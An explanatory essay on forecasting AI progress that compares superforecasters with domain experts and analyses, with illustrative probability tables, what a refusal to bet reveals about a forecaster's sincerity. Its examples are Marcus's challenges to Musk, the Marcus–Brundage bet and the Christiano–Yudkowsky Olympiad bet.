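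In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear weapons and climate change. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall, with no statistically significant differences between groups.

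However, the experts did clearly better on four questions about AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
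| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results was between two and four times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. The results are far from independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have been wrong about all of them. Multiplying the ratios together, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence. Its strength may be closer to that of a single question, or about 3 to 1.

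The institute's figures therefore support Todd's ranking on AI, but not the broader idea that experts generally predict better than superforecasters. The experts' record on AI was not impressive either, since they gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance.

They did little better on mathematics later. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the same institute, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, 60% is only 4% a year. Less than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In an even larger survey from December 2024, which Todd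 cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind.

Some specialists made the opposite mistake and overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, calculated that its measurable parts were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later raised this to about 75%. They would have lost many bets on the scenario's exact dates, although their general picture was more accurate than most.

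### Should a researcher be afraid to bet against a forecaster?

Suppose an AI researcher expects faster progress than a superforecaster does, and the superforecaster offers a bet. The researcher has little reason to think that the superforecaster's judgment about AI is better than their own. In 2022, the average superforecaster would have wanted to sell a 5-cent ticket that paid $1 if an AI achieved a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the average expert would have wanted to buy it. An expert who bought the ticket would have made 95 cents.

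The two groups' odds on the Olympiad differed by a factor of about four. That difference would be too small for careful people to bet on in Morris's example, where either side might hold almost conclusive private evidence. But neither group is likely to have had such strong evidence in 2022 about a contest three years away. They mainly disagreed about how to interpret trends that both could see, so the worry that the other side knew something private would have been a poor reason for an expert to refuse a bet.

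Superforecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve, so they would be expected to offer bets on slow progress even if they had learned nothing new. An offer from them to bet on faster progress than the researcher expects is more worrying, because it goes against their usual error.

However, forecasters may have learned from their mistakes. Todd writes that he had corrected two of his own by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. A researcher who assumes that forecasters will always be too slow could lose money.

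Even an equally accurate opponent can be worth listening to. In the 2022 study, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, because people made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. If a researcher has a credence of 0.75 and an equally skilled forecaster has one of 0.40, a simple compromise would be 0.575. A 60-cent ticket would then no longer be worth buying, though a 50-cent ticket would. The researcher should also give 0.575 when telling people their credence.

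For the same reason, it is riskier to bet against the combined forecast of a large group than against one of its members. Forecasters also have an advantage that has little to do with AI, which is knowing that when a question asks whether something unusual will happen by a certain date, the answer is usually no. Partly for this reason, a formula that predicted no change did at least as well as individual superforecasters and experts in the 2022 study. A researcher with a good sense of where the technology is going may still be too confident that each step will happen by the end of the year.

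A forecaster's good record is less useful for judging bets about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions whose answers were known and their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100, so a researcher could not use that accuracy to decide whose estimates were right.

Good general forecasting is also becoming easier to get. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on its test, which covers economic data, conflicts and other news. In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer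 2026 Results*). In the spring of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the professionals in the latest contest still did better than every individual AI system.

A researcher who receives an offer from a forecaster could therefore ask a good AI system for an estimate first. The system would offer little protection against an insider, because it would not have access to an unpublished release date. But it might identify a base rate or a clause in the resolution criteria that the researcher had missed, and an experienced forecaster's advantage is most likely to come from such details.

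## What does an AI researcher's refusal to bet show?

Suppose a researcher says there is a 75% chance that AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2028, then turns down a bet that looks good at that probability. The researcher may fear that the other side knows more, may not want the bother, or may never have believed the 75%. Onlookers usually cannot tell which, but they can estimate how often sincere and insincere people would turn down such a bet and compare the two rates.

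### How much weight a refusal deserves

A forecaster is insincere, in the sense used here, if their real credence was well below the one they announced. People who believed their forecast and lowered it because of the offer count as sincere. An onlooker might start with a 30% credence that the researcher is insincere, and expect insincere people to refuse the bet 95% of the time and sincere people 70% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative. Of 1,000 such forecasters, 300 would be insincere, and 285 of them would refuse. The other 700 would be sincere, and 490 of them would refuse too. So 285 of the 775 refusals, or about 37%, would come from insincere people, and the refusal should raise the onlooker's credence by only about seven percentage points.

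Sincere people would refuse less often if the terms were fair and the opponent clearly had no inside knowledge. If their refusal rate falls to 30%, only 210 refuse, and insincere people's share of the refusals rises to 285 of 495, or about 58%. If sincere people refuse 90% of the time, perhaps because their employers forbid such bets, a refusal provides almost no evidence of whether someone is sincere.

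| Share of sincere people who refuse | Chance of insincerity after a refusal | Chance of insincerity after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 18% |
| 70% | 37% | 7% |
| 30% | 58% | 3% |

An acceptance is stronger evidence than a refusal in every row, because insincere people hardly ever accept. Insincere people nearly always refuse, but critics can't conclude from this that anyone who refuses is probably insincere, because they must also count the sincere people who refuse. The conclusion also depends on the onlooker's initial estimate. An onlooker who initially put the probability of insincerity at 10% instead of 30% would raise it to only 26% after a refusal on the fairest terms in the table.

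### Marcus's offers to Musk

One well-known example involves Elon Musk, an executive rather than a researcher. In 2022 Musk predicted AGI by 2029, writing "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, offered to bet $100,000 against it. Other people soon raised the stake to $500,000, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five things in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

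Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should take the bet if he believed his forecast, and otherwise admit that it was a hunch. Musk did not reply. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) called him the "Chicken Executive Officer".

Musk ran Tesla, which was developing self-driving software and a robot, so he probably had more unpublished information about AI than Marcus did. Fear of Marcus's private information would therefore have been a poor excuse for refusing the bet. A better excuse would have been that Marcus had written the terms. He had proposed the film test in 2014, so he had spent years thinking about which tasks are hard for AI. The terms printed in The Next Web also don't specify who would judge whether a cook was competent or a program reliable.

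But Musk could have asked for a judge or a different test. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus mentions AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's suggestion to place the bet on Long Bets, a neutral website for public wagers, and says he is willing if Musk is. The terms were also fairly generous, since AI had to do only three of the five tasks for Musk to win and could therefore fail in the kitchen.

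The Next Web wrote that Musk's silence looked worse because he could easily afford to lose. His wealth rules out fear of losing the money, but it also means he had little to gain. At even odds and a credence of 0.75, a $500,000 bet is worth $250,000 on average. To someone with $200 billion, that is like 12 cents to someone with $100,000.

In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, challenged him again, this time for $1 million, which the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise to $10 million. Because the new bet was about Musk's own forecast, the terms were a weaker excuse for refusing than in 2022, but the odds were a stronger one. Someone who expects an event around a certain date gives it roughly a 50% chance of happening by then, so a bet at even odds is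 worth almost nothing to them. In 2022, Musk had said he would be surprised to be wrong, which suggests he was much more confident then.

A few days later, Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that he wouldn't take the bet in Musk's place either, because the forecast was almost certainly false. A prediction market gave a 93% chance that Musk would not accept. Anyone who agreed with that figure could learn very little from his silence. If they initially thought there was a 30% chance that Musk was insincere, his silence could raise it to at most 0.30/0.93, or about 32%, even if an insincere Musk would certainly have stayed silent.

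On 31 August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage, and most of the media*, says he offered Musk another $1 million and again got no response. With the first set of illustrative rates, three independent refusals would raise the chance of insincerity from 30% to 52%. But if Musk simply ignores challenges from critics, that habit explains all three refusals, so the later ones add little evidence and the figure should stay close to 37%.

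Musk may not be opposed to betting in general. *Elon Musk bet me $1 million* (Nolan, 2025) reports the podcaster Sam Harris's claim that Musk bet him $1 million on the number of Covid cases in the United States. If Harris is right, Musk's silence towards Marcus is slightly stronger evidence, because a general refusal to bet no longer explains it. However, Harris also says that the bet ended their friendship, which might make Musk less willing to bet again.

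Musk's 2024 forecast was wrong, but this is also only weak evidence that he was insincere, since people often sincerely believe forecasts that fail.

### A bet at ten to one

Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. On 30 December 2024, the two announced a bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following a new film to making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it fails, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

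Each man had an advantage that could have deterred the other from betting. Brundage might have known something about OpenAI's future models, and Marcus had written the tasks. They changed the terms to reduce Marcus's advantage. They left out tasks that needed a robot, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics, and agreed that a panel acceptable to both would judge the result. They also limited each task to roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task on proofs, they made it easier.

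The odds gave Marcus some protection against Brundage's possible inside knowledge. Brundage was in effect paying 91 cents for a ticket worth $1 if AI succeeds. Suppose Marcus gave AI a 20% chance of succeeding, and use the simple model where Brundage either knows the outcome or picks a side at random. Marcus should then have refused to sell at that price only if he was at least 95% sure that Brundage knew. At even odds, he should have refused if he was at least 60% sure.

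Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. They are right, because someone who sells a ticket for 91 cents has shown only that their credence is below 0.91. Brundage's side of the bet is better evidence of his credence, which should be above 0.91 if he cares only about the stakes. But he may also have valued the publicity. Both men promised to donate their money whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. If they would have donated the same amounts anyway, this makes losing less painful without changing the odds.

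### Why Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to change the world fairly smoothly, with rapid economic growth before the most dangerous systems arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks life could look fairly normal until AI suddenly becomes powerful enough to end the world. In a December 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano offered to bet on almost anything. He was frustrated that Yudkowsky kept saying reality surprises people who think like Christiano. If so, he argued, Yudkowsky should be able to name a future case where that way of thinking would fail.

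Yudkowsky expected the attempt to fail because he and Christiano would both predict the next few years by extending current trends. He thought test scores would often stay on trend because developers work to raise them, while people's impressions of a system's intelligence would be harder to manipulate but also much harder to bet on. He was nervous about how Christiano would define a break in a trend. He could name events that would favour Christiano's view, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. But Christiano's view did not require these events to happen soon, so Yudkowsky could lose a bet on them without having a clear way to win it.

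Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to betting on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one in three chance that a computer would prove it before the world economy was growing steadily at 7% a year. He guessed Yudkowsky's figure might be above 90%. Yudkowsky replied that he was mainly confident that such growth would not come before the end of the world. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65% if AI developed slowly and 40% if the end came within about five years. He wanted to see someone else's forecast of economic growth without AI before betting even at 80%, and they moved on.

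They did settle on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano explains in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he put the chance of an AI winning gold between 2022 and 2025 at less than 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They bet for reputation instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because his probability was twice Christiano's. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities for that result, 92% and 84%, were much closer.

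In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Christiano accepted that he had lost. He had also given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests, and neither system solved the hardest one in 2025.

Christiano had said in advance that the bet mostly tested a hunch about a field he had never worked in, and had little to do with their deeper disagreement. He and Yudkowsky had spent hours looking for a better bet, naming numbers and explaining what would change their minds, so their difficulty finding one is very weak evidence that either was insincere. It counts more against Yudkowsky's complaint that reality keeps surprising people like Christiano, because that complaint was about ordinary events and should have led to bets on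 them. Yudkowsky's forecast about the end of the world could be right even if he had nothing to bet on beforehand.

Adverse selection played only a small part. Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, suggested that Yudkowsky could side with superforecasters on questions where Christiano disagreed with them. Yudkowsky would not promise to, because the superforecasters had been wrong about AlphaGo, a program that beat a champion at the board game Go, and he thought Christiano had some expertise in the subject. This is close to Hartigan's point about the meteorologists, since Yudkowsky was worried about Christiano's skill rather than any secret information. Musk gave no reason for refusing, and in the other cases no one comes closer than Yudkowsky to giving adverse selection as their own reason.

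### Signs of caution and insincerity

What people do after refusing a bet can be better evidence than the refusal. Suppose half of the sincere people who refuse propose another bet, and only a tenth of the insincere ones do. Starting from the earlier figure of 37%, the chance of insincerity falls to about 10% if the researcher makes a counteroffer and rises to about 51% if not. These numbers are illustrative too, but they show why it is worth asking the researcher what they would accept. Several kinds of behaviour suggest caution:

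- Naming odds they would accept. The odds should also roughly fit the reason for refusing. In the simple model, someone who claims a credence of 0.90 but will pay only 10 cents for a ticket must be about 98% sure that the seller knows the outcome.
- Proposing other terms, as Marcus and Brundage did when they left out robotics. An insincere person can also ask for endless changes, so a complete proposal that the other side could accept at once is a better sign.
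- Betting with equally informed people. Someone who refuses a bet with an OpenAI engineer for fear of company secrets has no such reason to refuse a colleague who reads the same papers.
- Moving their stated credence. The earlier rule of "bet or update" means that a researcher who refuses because the other side probably knows something should usually change the forecast as well.

The clearest sign of insincerity is probably saying that an opponent must know something, then repeating the old forecast to the next interviewer with the same confidence. Refusing to name odds to anyone on a claim made with great certainty is also suspicious.

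But sincere people can fail most of these tests. The economist Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib in December 2024 that he had given Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning the presidential election and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. As he recalled, betting markets gave 60% to 65% and 25% to 30%. By his estimates, $100 of tickets on the popular vote would have been worth between $167 and $200. He bought none because a small win was not worth the trouble of opening an account, and his wife would have been unhappy if he lost a large sum. Trump won both. Sumner had published his estimates before the election, and nothing in his explanation suggests that he did not believe them. A better criticism would be that someone who thinks markets are so hard to beat should have moved his estimates closer to theirs.

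### Can one suspicion explain every refusal?

A researcher who turns down many bets can always say that each opponent might have known something. One way to check this explanation is Morris's test of whether the same hidden information could explain every choice. Suppose a researcher with a credence of 0.70 refuses the four offers in the table. In the simple model, each refusal makes sense only if the other person is likely enough to know the outcome. The right-hand column shows the minimum probability required.

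| Offer | Required chance that the other person knows |
|---|---|
| An engineer at an AI company sells a ticket for 60 cents | 22% |
| The same engineer offers to buy a ticket for 80 cents | 26% |
| A journalist sells a ticket for 50 cents | 40% |
| A cousin who works in a shoe shop sells a ticket for 40 cents | 56% |

The researcher can consistently refuse both of the engineer's bets by suspecting that the engineer knows whether AI will reach the milestone. If there is a 26% chance of that, the side the engineer takes is evidence of the outcome, and the researcher is right to refuse either way. The same suspicion would explain the refusals to the cousin only if the cousin were more than twice as likely as the engineer to know the outcome, so no sensible view of who knows what can explain all four refusals.

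Morris meant the test to detect ambiguity aversion, not to catch people lying about their beliefs. A researcher who fails it can no longer blame adverse selection for every refusal. But they may refuse because they dislike betting at unknown odds, hate publicity or, like Sumner, find betting tedious.

Musk has given no explanation to test, but a defender could try the same exercise. For the 2022 bet, they could say that Marcus knew how hard his own five tasks were. The 2024 bet was about Musk's own forecast, and by then Musk also ran an AI company, xAI, so the defender would have to suppose that Marcus knew something about the most advanced AI that Musk did not. It is much simpler to suppose that Musk did not care about the bets or did not hold his forecasts very firmly.

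### Do public forecasters owe anyone a price?

Writing on Econlib in 2016, Bryan Caplan called intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". One commenter defended him, pointing out that many people speak as if they were at least 90% certain but turn down odds of ten to one in their favour. At those odds, someone who is 90% certain would expect to gain an average of $8.90 for every dollar risked. Risk aversion can hardly explain refusing such a bet when the stake is $10.

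Another commenter made a stronger argument about people who use their forecasts to support laws. The commenter argued that if they aren't confident enough to risk a tiny part of their own savings, they shouldn't be confident enough to restrict other people's freedom. This applies to AI whenever a researcher wants governments to act on a forecast, whether by regulating companies or by leaving them alone. The argument isn't decisive, because a law can be worth having even if the danger is unlikely. Someone who supports safety rules because of a 10% risk of disaster doesn't have to bet that the disaster will happen, but they should be willing to say "10%" and not speak as if the disaster were certain.

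The main reply is that any open offer to bet carries a winner's curse. A forecaster with a large audience cannot check what every reader knows, and some readers may work at AI companies.

The expected loss to better-informed bettors depends on the number of tickets. Suppose a researcher with a credence of 0.70 offers to buy or sell up to 100 tickets at 70 cents each. If a tenth of the trades are with people who know the outcome and the others choose sides at random, the researcher loses an average of $4.20 on 100 tickets. Buying at 65 cents and selling at 75 would avoid this average loss. The risk of trading with better-informed people is therefore a good reason not to promise unlimited bets at a single price, but a much weaker reason to refuse to name any prices.

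A limit on the number of tickets does not resolve Sumner's other objections on Econlib. He expects that accepting one bet would lead hostile readers to demand many more. Some bets would be too vague to settle, and some readers might not pay. Since he would always pay his own debts, that risk gives the other side an advantage in every bet. He could post prices and have a trusted third party hold the money, but arranging that is the kind of chore he wants to avoid.

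Commenters on Caplan's post also disagreed about whether small bets prove anything. Some thought a professor who risks $100 over five years is just making a public prediction and calling it a bet. Others replied that the main benefit of a bet is that both sides have to agree on exactly what they are predicting. If so, a researcher can provide much of that benefit without betting, by publishing a probability, a date and a rule for deciding who was right. Sumner gave his probabilities before the election, so readers could check them afterwards even though he never made a bet.
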